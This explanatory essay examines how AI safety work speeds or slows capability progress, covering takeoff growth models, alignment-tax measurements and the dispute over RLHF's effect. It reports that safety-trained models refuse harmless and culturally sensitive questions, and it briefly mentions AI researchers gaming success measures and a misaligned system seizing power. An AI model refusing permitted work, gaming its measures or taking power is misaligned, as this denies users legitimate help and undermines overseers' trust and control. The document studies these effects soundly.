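# How Alignment and Safety Work Change the Speed of AI Capability Progress

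## How takeoff models work and where safety effort would enter them

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from automating some work to far exceeding humans at nearly all of it. The speed of takeoff is how long this takes, and estimates vary widely. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave a median of three years for the main stretch, with a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than twenty years. A fast takeoff leaves less time to act on early signs of danger and to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but cannot yet do much harm, as Davidson explains in the longer *Takeoff speeds report*.

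Forecasters mostly approach the question with economic growth models that track computing power ("compute"), researchers, and the share of research that AI can do by itself. These models rarely represent safety work separately. Safety work here means all effort spent on making AI behave as intended and on preventing harm: alignment research, testing, monitoring, security and restraint in deployment. It could slow capability progress, which is the rate at which the best existing AI systems, released or not, become able to do more. Tests take time, monitoring uses compute, and a company may decide to pause. But safety work could also speed up progress, since researchers and paying customers get more out of a system that reliably does what they ask.

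### AI that does AI research

A feedback loop makes a fast takeoff conceivable. People used to do all the work of improving AI. As AI systems take over parts of that work, each improvement also adds to the labor available to produce the next one.

AI is already speeding up AI research, though it is hard to tell by how much. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, compared estimates of how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The evaluation group METR had measured a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. In an internal survey that April, staff at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, estimated a speed-up of 4 times on average, which the forecasters suspect is too high. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates 2 times. AI research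 as a whole speeds up by less than this, because coding is only part of the work.

One equation captures the loop well enough for most purposes:

(dA/dt)/A = k·(C·A)^λ·A^(−β)

A is the software level, meaning how much a developer gets out of each unit of compute. If A doubles, one chip can do what used to take two. The left-hand side is the growth rate of A. C is the compute used for research, and k is a constant that sets the scale.

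The product C·A stands for the research workforce once AI does the research. Twice as many chips can run twice as many AI researchers, and so can software that is twice as efficient. (During the years when humans still do much of the work, their labour belongs in the bracket too. And real research needs compute for experiments as well as for running AI researchers, a distinction that a single C hides.)

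The exponent λ measures the returns to more parallel research. If λ is 1, doubling the workforce doubles the rate of progress. If it is 0.5, doubling the workforce raises the rate by only 41%, because teams duplicate each other's work and some steps must wait for others. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. For the same research effort, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β.

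If C stays fixed and the software doubles once, the workforce also doubles, which multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ. But the remaining ideas are harder to find, which divides the rate by 2^β. When λ exceeds β, the first effect is larger, so the next doubling takes less time than the last. With invented values of λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, each doubling takes about 87% as long as the one before. If the first takes twelve months, the second takes about ten and a half and the third about nine. Software has limits, and β would have to rise as research approached them. Otherwise, the shrinking intervals would add up to infinitely good software in under eight years. But progress could become very fast before research got close to those limits.

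When β exceeds λ, each software doubling takes longer than the last unless researchers get more chips. If compute grows at a steady rate, software growth settles at λ/(β − λ) times that rate, so the pace of software progress depends on spending on chips.

It is still uncertain whether AI software progress is above or below the threshold for acceleration. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* uses r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. This corresponds to λ/β, so a value above 1 means acceleration. Before adjusting for a shortage of compute for experiments, Davidson put the probability of acceleration from software alone at about 85%, with r around 3 and a plausible range of 0.5 to 6. That adjustment could be large. One of the underlying estimates, r = 2.9, comes from years of progress in image recognition when researchers' compute was also growing fast,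 and Davidson grants that perhaps half the gains would have appeared without that growth.

The AI Futures Project's later *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a more cautious forecast. If nothing improves except AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, each doubling of the research speed-up takes 20% longer than the last in the median case, though the doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. The two figures measure somewhat different things, so they do not directly contradict each other. Still, any estimate of how many months a safety measure would delay progress depends on a number about which careful forecasters disagree this much.

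### Three models and their treatment of safety

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model puts the loop inside a simulation of the whole economy. Its central quantity is the effective compute in the largest training run, which is software quality times the computing operations a dollar buys times the dollars spent. At each time step, the simulation calculates this quantity and uses it to set the share of cognitive tasks that AI can automate. The simulation then adds AI labour to human labour in software research, hardware research and the rest of the economy, and all three grow before the next step.

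Davidson defines takeoff as the period between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. His best guess is that this requires 10,000 times more effective compute, though anything from 10 times to 100 million times seems plausible. Rising human investment alone would achieve this increase in about twelve years. That falls to about five years if AI also helps with the research, and the median across 10,000 simulations with varying inputs is about three years.

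Davidson acknowledges several limitations of the model. It assumes no delay between developing an AI system and using it, or in moving people to new work after AI takes over their tasks. It also assumes that capabilities improve smoothly as inputs grow, and it omits data and training environments from those inputs. Investment follows assumed growth rates, which jump when the world "wakes up" to AI's potential, and does not depend on investors' incentives. The model also cannot forecast when AI would become dangerous if misaligned.

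Davidson corrects for some of this by hand, lengthening takeoff in his personal forecast by roughly 30% to account for delays in deployment, moving workers and tedious tasks such as gathering data. This allowance includes ordinary testing and gradual release, but expressly excludes an unusually large effort to slow down out of caution about catastrophe, such as holding back deployment for more than six months. Davidson also expects superintelligence within about a year of full automation, unless people purposefully slow down.

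So safety has only a small place in the forecast, which rests on Davidson's assumption that lags will be short where AI does AI research or helps make chips, because such work faces fewer regulations and no distrustful customers. This is reasonable as far as outside pressure goes, but it leaves out the developer's own distrust, which could be a reason to check the AI's research slowly or restrict what the AI can access.

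Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, built *GATE* (2025) to simulate the economic effects of automation. It combines a compute-based model of AI development with models of automation and economic growth. According to the AI Futures Project, it handles the automation of research much as Davidson does, and its median settings put human-level AI in 2034. Its distinguishing feature is that it calculates how much people invest instead of assuming it, with adjustment costs that make sudden changes expensive.

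None of the model's three components directly represents safety effort. But Epoch AI's interactive version lets users try different policy interventions, so the model can represent some regulation. Because investment responds to conditions inside the model, anything that changes the return on AI can also affect the supply of chips. A burdensome safety rule would lower that return, and better reliability would raise it.

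The AI Futures Project's model represents the work inside a leading AI company in more detail. It starts with the automation of coding, then tracks AI's "research taste", the skill of setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them, until AI matches the best human researcher. After that, AI improves itself, and outcomes in the model range from superintelligence within months to an intelligence explosion that stalls until more compute is available.

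The AI Futures Project has changed how it treats deliberate delay in its forecasts. Its earlier documents implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, but some of the forecasters assumed there would be none. Since August 2026, the group has based its forecasts on the assumption that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown such as government intervention.

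The same update added a simulation of the leading company's training runs, so a software improvement now has to go through training before it makes AI more capable. This lengthens takeoff somewhat and lets the group estimate the effect of policies that reduce the compute available for AI development. The change came from the AI Futures Project's work on *AI 2040*, which it offers as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In that scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

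There may also be an opposite effect, in which too little safety work slows AI down. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, finds it plausible that "epistemics and alignment" will be the bottleneck on fully automated coding. An AI system may write excellent code and still be of limited use if nobody can rely on its account of what the code does. Such weaknesses have already held down the measured speed-up, so a forecast that extends the trend includes them to some degree. But if epistemics and alignment improve more slowly than technical skill, and technical skill is worth little without them, the speed-up will grow more slowly than the trend predicts.

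### Where safety work can change the pace

Safety work can enter these models at five points. It can change the share of compute and staff left for capability research, the time on the critical path, the usefulness of AI labour, or the money that funds compute. It can also interrupt development.

The share left for capability research is the easiest to put into the equation. Suppose a developer moves a tenth of its research compute to safety. C falls by 10%, and the growth rate is multiplied by 0.9^λ. If λ is 0.5, growth slows by about 5%, and a year's progress takes almost three weeks longer. The slowdown is less than 10% because, when λ is below 1, each added unit of compute contributes less than the one before.

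A month of testing slows the frontier only if the test lies on the critical path, the chain of steps that sets the finishing date. If researchers go on using a new model while others test it, the test may not delay them at all. If they have to wait, the loop has a minimum length. A reviewer of Davidson's work pointed out in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that growth can run away towards infinity only if the delay between making an advance and using it shrinks towards zero. Any fixed minimum delay therefore rules out the most extreme outcomes, but it does not make takeoff slow, because growth can still be faster than exponential. Halstead similarly allows for unknown bottlenecks by giving each simulated takeoff a 25% chance of a minimum length of six months.

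The term C·A counts every AI researcher as if its work were sound, but one that games its success measure, or whose every result a human has to check, contributes less. Safety work can raise the usefulness of AI labour through training that makes AI researchers more reliable, or lower it through training that makes them refuse legitimate work.

Funding affects how fast C grows over the years. Customers who trust AI products buy more of them, and the revenue pays for chips. A scandal or an expensive rule can reduce spending on chips. GATE calculates investment within the model. Davidson's model lets spending on compute rise with the economy but otherwise assumes its growth. The AI Futures Project's model takes projected compute growth as an input and uses revenue mainly to gauge how capable AI has become. A user would have to change the inputs by hand to study the effect of trust in Davidson's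 model or the AI Futures Project's.

Interruptions are the bluntest of the five. A law, an accident or a developer's own decision can stop training, or the company's internal use of AI, for weeks or years. The pause may delay progress by less than its full length, because unused compute, algorithms or data may build up (an "overhang") and allow faster progress when the pause ends.

All of this concerns the frontier, meaning the best AI that exists anywhere. It can advance at a very different speed from public access. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* similarly distinguishes a takeoff in capabilities from a takeoff in impact. Regulation and safety concerns might keep advanced AI out of most of the economy for decades while capabilities improve rapidly. In the extreme case, AI has almost no economic effect until a misaligned system suddenly takes power.

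This gap already exists on a smaller scale. The AI Futures Project dates Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 7 April 2026 and the start of its internal deployment, when the company began using the model for its own work, to 24 February. Anthropic's engineers could therefore use the model for six weeks before its release. A rule that delayed release by another six weeks would have made outsiders wait longer but left the company's own research largely unchanged, unless it lost enough sales to affect how many chips it could buy. A rule that delayed internal deployment would have affected that research directly.

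## How much performance safety training costs a model

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict vast amounts of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, reason at length before answering, and refuse harmful requests. If learning to refuse harmful requests makes a model worse at maths or coding, safety training lowers the quality of the AI labour that a fast takeoff depends on.

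This loss is part of the alignment tax, which in its broad sense covers any performance, compute or time that a developer gives up for safety. A narrower sense is easier to measure, because it needs only a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as

tax = Φ(before) − Φ(after)

where Φ is the model's score on tests of general ability, before and after safety training. A model that falls from 60% to 55% has paid a tax of 5 percentage points. The tax can be negative, and it can be large on one test and close to zero on another.

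### Early findings and an explanation

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested whether one of the mildest possible interventions lowered performance. They left the models unchanged and put a long prompt before each request, made up of 14 invented conversations with a helpful assistant. Small models then did worse on language and coding tests, presumably because the prompt interfered with their answers. Large models, with up to 52 billion parameters (the numbers, or weights, that training adjusts), did about as well as before.

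Changing the weights reduced performance more. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes training OpenAI's GPT-3 with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pushes a model towards answers that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. The resulting model, InstructGPT, handled customers' requests much better than GPT-3 but did worse at reading comprehension, picking the sensible continuation of a passage, and translating French into English.

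The OpenAI team recovered most of the lost performance by mixing pretraining text back in during RLHF, with eight pretraining examples for every answer the model generated in training. The model then beat GPT-3 at continuing passages, but still did worse at translation and on two reading tests. In a small version of the model, a stronger penalty for drifting away from the original model failed to restore the lost scores, even at 100 times the usual strength. The final training run used less than 2% as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining.

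Safety training can harm skills such as reading comprehension because many of the weights it changes also serve those skills. At each training step, software calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and relative size of the change to each weight that would make the desired answer more likely. A change that makes refusal more likely can therefore make the model worse at maths, coding or recalling facts. Sun, Zhang and colleagues compare this to the way neural networks forget old tasks while learning new ones, but caution that it is only one of several causes, along with poor data and badly chosen training settings.

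The form of the safety training data also affects performance, especially for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Safety examples often contain a very short thought followed by a refusal. A model trained on them may learn to think briefly as well as to refuse, which would make it worse at hard maths problems.

### The Safety Tax experiments

The best-known measurements of how much performance a model loses from safety training come from Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*. They started with s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters that other researchers had built from an ordinary chat model, Qwen-32B-instruct. They then safety-trained it with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate written examples.

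"Safety Tax" compared two datasets for safety training, each with 1,000 harmful questions. In DirectRefusal, every question is paired with the same thought, "I should not answer this question!", and a refusal. SafeChain has long, varied thoughts about why someone might be asking and what harm an answer could do. The paper measured harm by putting 1,000 new harmful questions to each model and using a classifier to count the harmful answers. It measured reasoning with competition maths (AIME24 and MATH500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

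| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Reasoning average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but cost 31 points of reasoning, more than reasoning training had added in the first place. SafeChain cost only 7 points, but the model still answered almost a third of the harmful questions. (The makers of SafeChain had reported that their data could even improve reasoning on some tests, which Huang and colleagues did not find.)

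Results from two more 32B models, built from the same chat model, suggest that safety training doesn't lower performance by a fixed amount. DirectRefusal lowered each model's GPQA score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the score of one model, LIMO, by 8 points without making it safer, as its harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. The other model, which had been trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese reasoning model, lost only one point with SafeChain, or two questions out of 198. But its harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suspect that its score dropped so little because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, so they resembled what the model would have written itself.

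These experiments show how much damage careless safety training can do. The researchers trained a finished model on a set of harmful questions five times over, with no ordinary problems mixed in to preserve its other skills. This took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips. They did not test reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek used for the corresponding stage of R1.

### Methods that reduce the loss

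Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed up the clue about familiar text in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. Before training, they had the model rewrite each safety example in its own words, and they kept the original if the rewrite rambled or commented on the task. In an experiment with 600 examples, reasoning accuracy rose from 29% when none were rewritten to 66% when all were. Unfamiliar text therefore seems to cause much of the lost accuracy, although rewriting may also have helped by making the thoughts longer and more varied.

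Training on the rewritten examples improved safety slightly less than training on the original DirectRefusal data. For the 7B version of s1.1, the average share of safe responses on three tests rose from 38% to 96% with the rewritten examples, and to 99.5% with the original data. When training adjusted only a small set of added weights, the rewritten examples raised safety to 99% with no loss of reasoning ability.

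Much of the usual safety training also appears unnecessary. Training on ten DirectRefusal examples raised the same model's safety average to 89%, which suggests that it could already recognise harmful requests and needed little training to refuse them. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, similarly made a 3B reasoning model safer with 30 training prompts while keeping most of its maths accuracy.

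Sun, Zhang and colleagues intervene in the weight changes themselves. They take a few hundred examples of general tasks, such as following instructions and answering truthfully, and calculate the gradients for these. Together, the gradients mark out the directions in which a small change to the weights would affect those skills. The method then removes from each safety update the part that lies along these directions:

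g′ = g − U(Uᵀg)

Here g is the safety gradient, the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the protected directions, and g′ is the update that remains. Because the model keeps changing, the method recalculates U every few steps. Training with this method took 2 hours 56 minutes, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for plain fine-tuning and a little over four hours for fine-tuning with general data mixed in.

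The method protects some abilities better than others. After two stages of ordinary safety training, the chat model Qwen2.5-7B lost 12 points on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and the method recovered nearly all of them. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, ordinary training lowered the score by little more than one point, and the protected version did slightly worse than the unprotected one. A remedy that takes less computation is to average the weights from before and after safety training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that an earlier comparison found this the best of several options. But when Sun, Zhang and colleagues tried it on Qwen, it recovered most of the lost instruction-following and lowered the safety score on one test of harmful requests from 96% to 73%.

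*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar projection within reinforcement learning. It trains the model on harmful requests together with ordinary maths, coding and knowledge problems. On harmful requests, the model is rewarded for identifying the danger, keeping harmful content out of both its reasoning and its answer, making the two consistent, and offering a safe alternative. If the safety gradient points against the reasoning gradient, the method removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient.

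| Source and model | Test | Before | Ordinary safety training | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, s1.1-7B | Average of four reasoning tests | 57.8 | 18.5 | 48.7 |
| Xie and colleagues, s1.1-32B | Average of four reasoning tests | 68.4 | 47.0 | 60.1 |
| Sun, Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | IFEval | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| Sun, Zhang and colleagues, Llama3.1-8B | IFEval | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
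| *SAVeR²*, DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | Average of five general tests | 65.5 | 61.8 | 64.8 |
| *SAVeR²*, DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | Average of five general tests | 73.4 | 72.5 | 73.8 |
| *SAVeR²*, DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | MMLU | 86.6 | not given | 85.3 |

The projection does less than one might expect to keep losses small in the *SAVeR²* rows. Without the projection, the 7B model scored 2.5 points lower on MATH500 and about one point lower on a coding test. Even plain reinforcement learning with a single reward for safe answers, the "ordinary" training in those rows, lowered scores by less than 4 points. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on answers it wrote itself, so its training data contains little of the unfamiliar text that Xie and colleagues blame.

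The starting model matters too. Training on STAR-1, another set of about 1,000 safety examples, lowered the performance of s1.1-7B by 17 points in tests by Xie and colleagues, but lowered that of the 7B DeepSeek model in the *SAVeR²* comparison by only 4. The two teams used different benchmarks, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, a gap this wide suggests that it would be misleading to quote any single number as the alignment tax.

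### Unneeded refusals

Safety training can make a model less useful without reducing its reasoning ability, by causing it to refuse harmless requests. Maths and coding benchmarks don't detect this loss because none of their questions look dangerous.

The 7B model from *SAVeR²* lost less than one point on its general average, but its refusals of harmless requests rose from 4.7% to 47.7% across three sets of test prompts. Adding harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to the training data lowered that rate to 22.3%, while average safety on two tests fell from 99% to 96%. Test-writers choose many of these test prompts because they look suspicious, so the refusal rate in everyday use would be much lower.

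*How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refused real survey questions about values in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. Models with full post-training refused 23.9% of questions on sensitive subjects, such as domestic violence and religious tolerance, compared with 12.4% of uncontroversial ones. The gap reached 37.6 points in one Arabic-specialised model but was close to zero in OpenAI's GPT-5, which also gave the most accurate answers on the sensitive questions. Among the 17 models of known size, the gap did not reliably grow or shrink with size.

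A model that refuses to answer a question usually still has the relevant knowledge. When a model refused, the researchers looked at the probabilities it had assigned to the possible answers. On average, these matched the human survey data better than the answers it gave when it did not refuse. Suppressing the model's internal signal for refusal made it answer. A developer can therefore reverse a performance loss caused by refusals more easily than one caused by damage to the underlying skill.

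Other effects of post-training fit neither category. For example, it can make a model better or worse at predicting what people do, depending on the situation. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pretrained models with their post-trained versions at predicting people's choices in games. In games with many rounds, where players bluff and retaliate, the pretrained version predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. In one-shot games, the post-trained version won about four times as often as it lost.

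### From lost points to lost time

Most of these figures come from open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters that researchers fine-tuned after someone else had finished training them. None of the before-and-after scores comes from a leading proprietary model. A frontier developer can plan safety training from the start, mix it with other training, and compare many recipes before choosing one. The result for DeepSeek-R1, by far the largest model here, fits the view that a careful developer loses little performance, but it rests on a single knowledge test.

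Comparisons of finished models also suggest that safety and reasoning can coexist. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found that the three safest of 32 models were all reasoning models, two of them from OpenAI. But reasoning alone does not make a model safe. When Latif and colleagues switched on the reasoning mode in four small Qwen3 models, unsafe answers rose by 2 to 9 points in all four.

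Differences of a few points may also be noise. With 198 questions, a GPQA score near 60% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. AIME24 has only 30 questions, so the 10-point loss from SafeChain amounts to three problems. The 31-point loss from DirectRefusal is far too large to be noise, but many of the smaller gaps between methods could be. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

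Even if safety training makes a model less capable, it does not necessarily slow frontier progress, because the developer still has the version from before the training. The loss can slow progress if the developer uses the safer version for its own research, or if weaker products bring in less money for chips. The developer could let its researchers use an unrestricted version, but it has the most reason to distrust that version.

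Suppose using the safer version for research reduces the useful work from each unit of compute by 5%. This number is invented, and no one knows how to convert benchmark points into research output. In the growth equation, the reduction has the same effect as cutting research compute by 5%. With λ at 0.5 and a fixed stock of chips, a twelve-month takeoff would take about ten days longer.

If the developer's stock of chips is growing, it can make up the difference. With compute tripling every year, adding the missing 5% takes 17 days. When β exceeds λ, so that growth in compute sets the long-run pace, software progress eventually returns to its old rate and stays about 17 days behind where it would have been. As long as the loss stays constant, this delay does not grow with later generations of models.

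A lasting slowdown requires the performance loss from safety training to keep growing. If safety training reduced a model's useful work by 5% in one generation, 10% in the next and 15% in the one after, the developer would fall further behind where it would otherwise have been. The loss could grow this way if more capable models needed restrictions on more tasks, especially tasks that AI research depends on, though better training methods would reduce it.

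There is little evidence on which effect is stronger. In tests by Sun, Zhang and colleagues, plain safety fine-tuning lowered the IFEval scores of Qwen models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters by about 5, 3 and 7 points respectively, showing no clear trend with size. Each new model also needs its own safety training. If the developer's researchers have to wait for it, the delay recurs with every generation, even when the training doesn't reduce the finished model's performance.

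## Whether RLHF sped up AI progress

Safety training can also make a model more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) somewhat reduced InstructGPT's test performance, but it made language models much easier to use, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT. Many of the people who developed RLHF worried about AI safety. It is therefore the leading candidate for a large capability externality, a gain in general capability that is a by-product of safety research.

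### How RLHF works

A pretrained language model continues a text the way a web page might, which is often not what the user wants. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it wrote three more story assignments. When they asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it wrote four multiple-choice options and stopped. GPT-3 answered the code question about half the time, so it had some of the skill but didn't use it reliably.

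OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate those answers. This stage used about 13,000 prompts, most of them from OpenAI's customers or the contractors.

The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. From these rankings, a separate reward model learned to give each answer a score, r. The usual formula turns a difference in scores into a prediction of which answer a person would prefer:

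P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the scores are equal, the predicted chance is 50%. If A scores one point higher, it is 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the contractors' choices as well as possible.

In the final stage, the language model answered another 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored each answer, and reinforcement learning changed the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody had to read these answers, so a limited amount of human judgement could guide a lot of training. A developer can also collect new rankings of the improved model's answers and repeat the process.

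Comparing answers works well for tasks where people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can write or define one. About 57% of customers' requests were for brainstorming or writing tasks such as stories, which have no single correct answer.

### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. On tasks where answers should use only information in the request, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

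The final RLHF run took less than 2% as much compute as pretraining, so the team concluded that spending more on alignment was a better investment at the time than training larger models, for its customers' requests.

An early blog post, *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, recommended RLHF even to people interested purely in capabilities, because it gave equal performance with about 100 times fewer parameters. The performance was equal only in how well raters thought the answers served typical customers. The small model had not acquired the large one's knowledge, and RLHF mainly helped users get at abilities the model already had.

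OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in November 2022. By January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application on record.

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models. The reward often comes from an automatic check, such as whether a maths answer is correct or a program passes its tests, instead of from human preferences. RLHF gave developers experience and some of the software for running reinforcement learning on large language models. But reinforcement learning is much older than RLHF, and anyone with a strong model and a supply of checkable problems had good reason to try it. It is hard to tell how much sooner reasoning models arrived because of RLHF. The estimates below date from around the time of ChatGPT's release and do not account for any such effect.

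### The dispute over its effect

Two months after that release, Paul Christiano, one of RLHF's developers, responded to the charge that it had hastened dangerous AI. *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) argued that RLHF was not yet very important to AI companies' profits, because imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and that other people would have developed it anyway as it became more valuable. Christiano also expected safety researchers to contribute little to capabilities by accident, because they were a small part of the field, were not trying to speed it up, and worked where adding people brings diminishing returns.

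Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, disagreed. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he called practical alignment work "extremely accelerationist" because it makes AI more attractive to customers, investors and governments. His example was Tay, an earlier Microsoft chatbot that users could easily provoke into saying terrible things. He argued that if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, newspapers would still have been giving AI only minor mentions.

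Whether RLHF deserves the credit for this depends on what developers would have used instead. Christiano guessed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. OpenAI had released two similar models: text-davinci-002, trained to imitate highly rated answers, and text-davinci-003, trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference between them. Some of that difference may not come from RLHF, since OpenAI could also have changed the training data.

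The InstructGPT experiments show a clearer advantage. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred InstructGPT to a version trained only by imitation 73% of the time. They also trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of public language tasks that other groups had rewritten as instructions. Raters preferred InstructGPT to each of these versions almost 80% of the time. These rates measure how often raters preferred InstructGPT's answers, but not how much better the answers were. A developer without RLHF could also have spent the money on more and better examples to imitate.

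A model's worst answers may matter more than its typical ones when a company decides whether to release a chatbot. One commenter on Christiano's essay suspected that RLHF did little to improve good answers but did more to prevent bad ones. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, the forum where the discussion took place, pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became known for hostile behaviour in early 2023. An outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took its behaviour as a sign that imitation alone could not produce a viable product. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. Bing is weak evidence for either side because how Microsoft trained it is a guess.

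Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about why ChatGPT was so successful. Habryka attributed most of the success to RLHF. Christiano gave more weight to OpenAI having trained ChatGPT for conversation and made it easy for anyone to try, at a time when few people had noticed how good language models had become. On this view, the public would have noticed soon anyway, perhaps when GPT-4 came out.

### What an early arrival is worth

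If others would eventually have developed RLHF, safety researchers sped up progress only during the time before others caught up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that RLHF makes progress 10% faster and that safety researchers introduced it 12 months before anyone else would have. The field then gains 10% of 12 months, or 1.2 months of progress. Crediting them with the speedup over ten years would give 12 months of progress, which is too high because the field would have had RLHF for nine of those years anyway.

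The safety benefits should be discounted for the same reason. If RLHF was about to appear anyway, the people who developed it early gave safety research a head start, but they can't take credit for all the benefits that followed. Christiano accepts both points. The essay's main argument for the work is that researchers need basic methods before they can study harder problems, so having those methods sooner was useful. When a commenter suggested that RLHF's net effect would be neutral if it was inevitable, Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters a lot.

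Nobody has measured how much earlier RLHF arrived because of safety work. Christiano thought that another team at OpenAI, led by John Schulman, would have built it or something equally good anyway. Habryka objected that Schulman was also motivated by safety, and that no lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF training except Anthropic, some of whose staff had come from OpenAI. FLAN and T0 show that other groups were also trying to make models follow instructions in 2021, though they trained the models to imitate example answers instead of using RLHF.

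Conjecture, an AI safety company, argued in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) that markets can be slow to find even simple methods. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step. A small circle of people around the text game *AI Dungeon* knew of it for a few years before it became widely known. Since the trick took almost no effort to try, this is a good reason to take the possibility of a delay of years seriously. But Conjecture also notes that there was little market pressure on AI research before ChatGPT. There is far more now, so others would probably have needed less time to find a useful safety method invented today on their own.

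Conjecture also argued that small early gains have large consequences because progress is roughly exponential for a time. On an exponential curve, the absolute gap from an early 5% gain keeps growing, but the time saved stays the same. If the gain saves two weeks at the start, every later milestone also arrives two weeks early.

The growth equation from the first section suggests that the time saved can shrink. A head start in software is a fixed amount of finished research, which a developer with more chips could later do faster. If research compute triples every year regardless of the head start, and λ is 0.5, a one-month head start shrinks to about ten days after two years. It stays at one month if the chips also arrive a month earlier, and it grows if investment rises faster from then on. The long-run effect of RLHF therefore depends heavily on how much money it attracted.

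Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to AI investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so the addition would be 2–5%. Christiano thought an increase of that size could bring artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) forward by one or two weeks. With compute tripling every year, growth of 2–5% takes 7 to 16 days, which is similar to Christiano's estimate.

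Christiano estimated that ChatGPT's release as a whole sped up AI progress by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because the new money would go more directly towards general intelligence than most AI spending, and because there was some chance that the race had a much larger effect. These are rough guesses about ChatGPT as a whole, so the share due to RLHF is smaller, and the share due to its early arrival may be smaller still. The essay's "wild guess" is that Christiano's own work on RLHF and language models from 2017 to 2020 sped up progress by a few days.

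Speeding up AI by a few weeks may still matter if AI is close to being dangerous. Conjecture warned that small accelerations add up if every safety researcher excuses their own. Christiano answered that slowing AI by keeping it hard to use also has a downside, because people would underestimate what AI could do and progress would be more abrupt once they found out. Conjecture replied that revealing hidden capabilities itself speeds up AI, since developers then build them into later models.

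### The estimate for safety research as a whole

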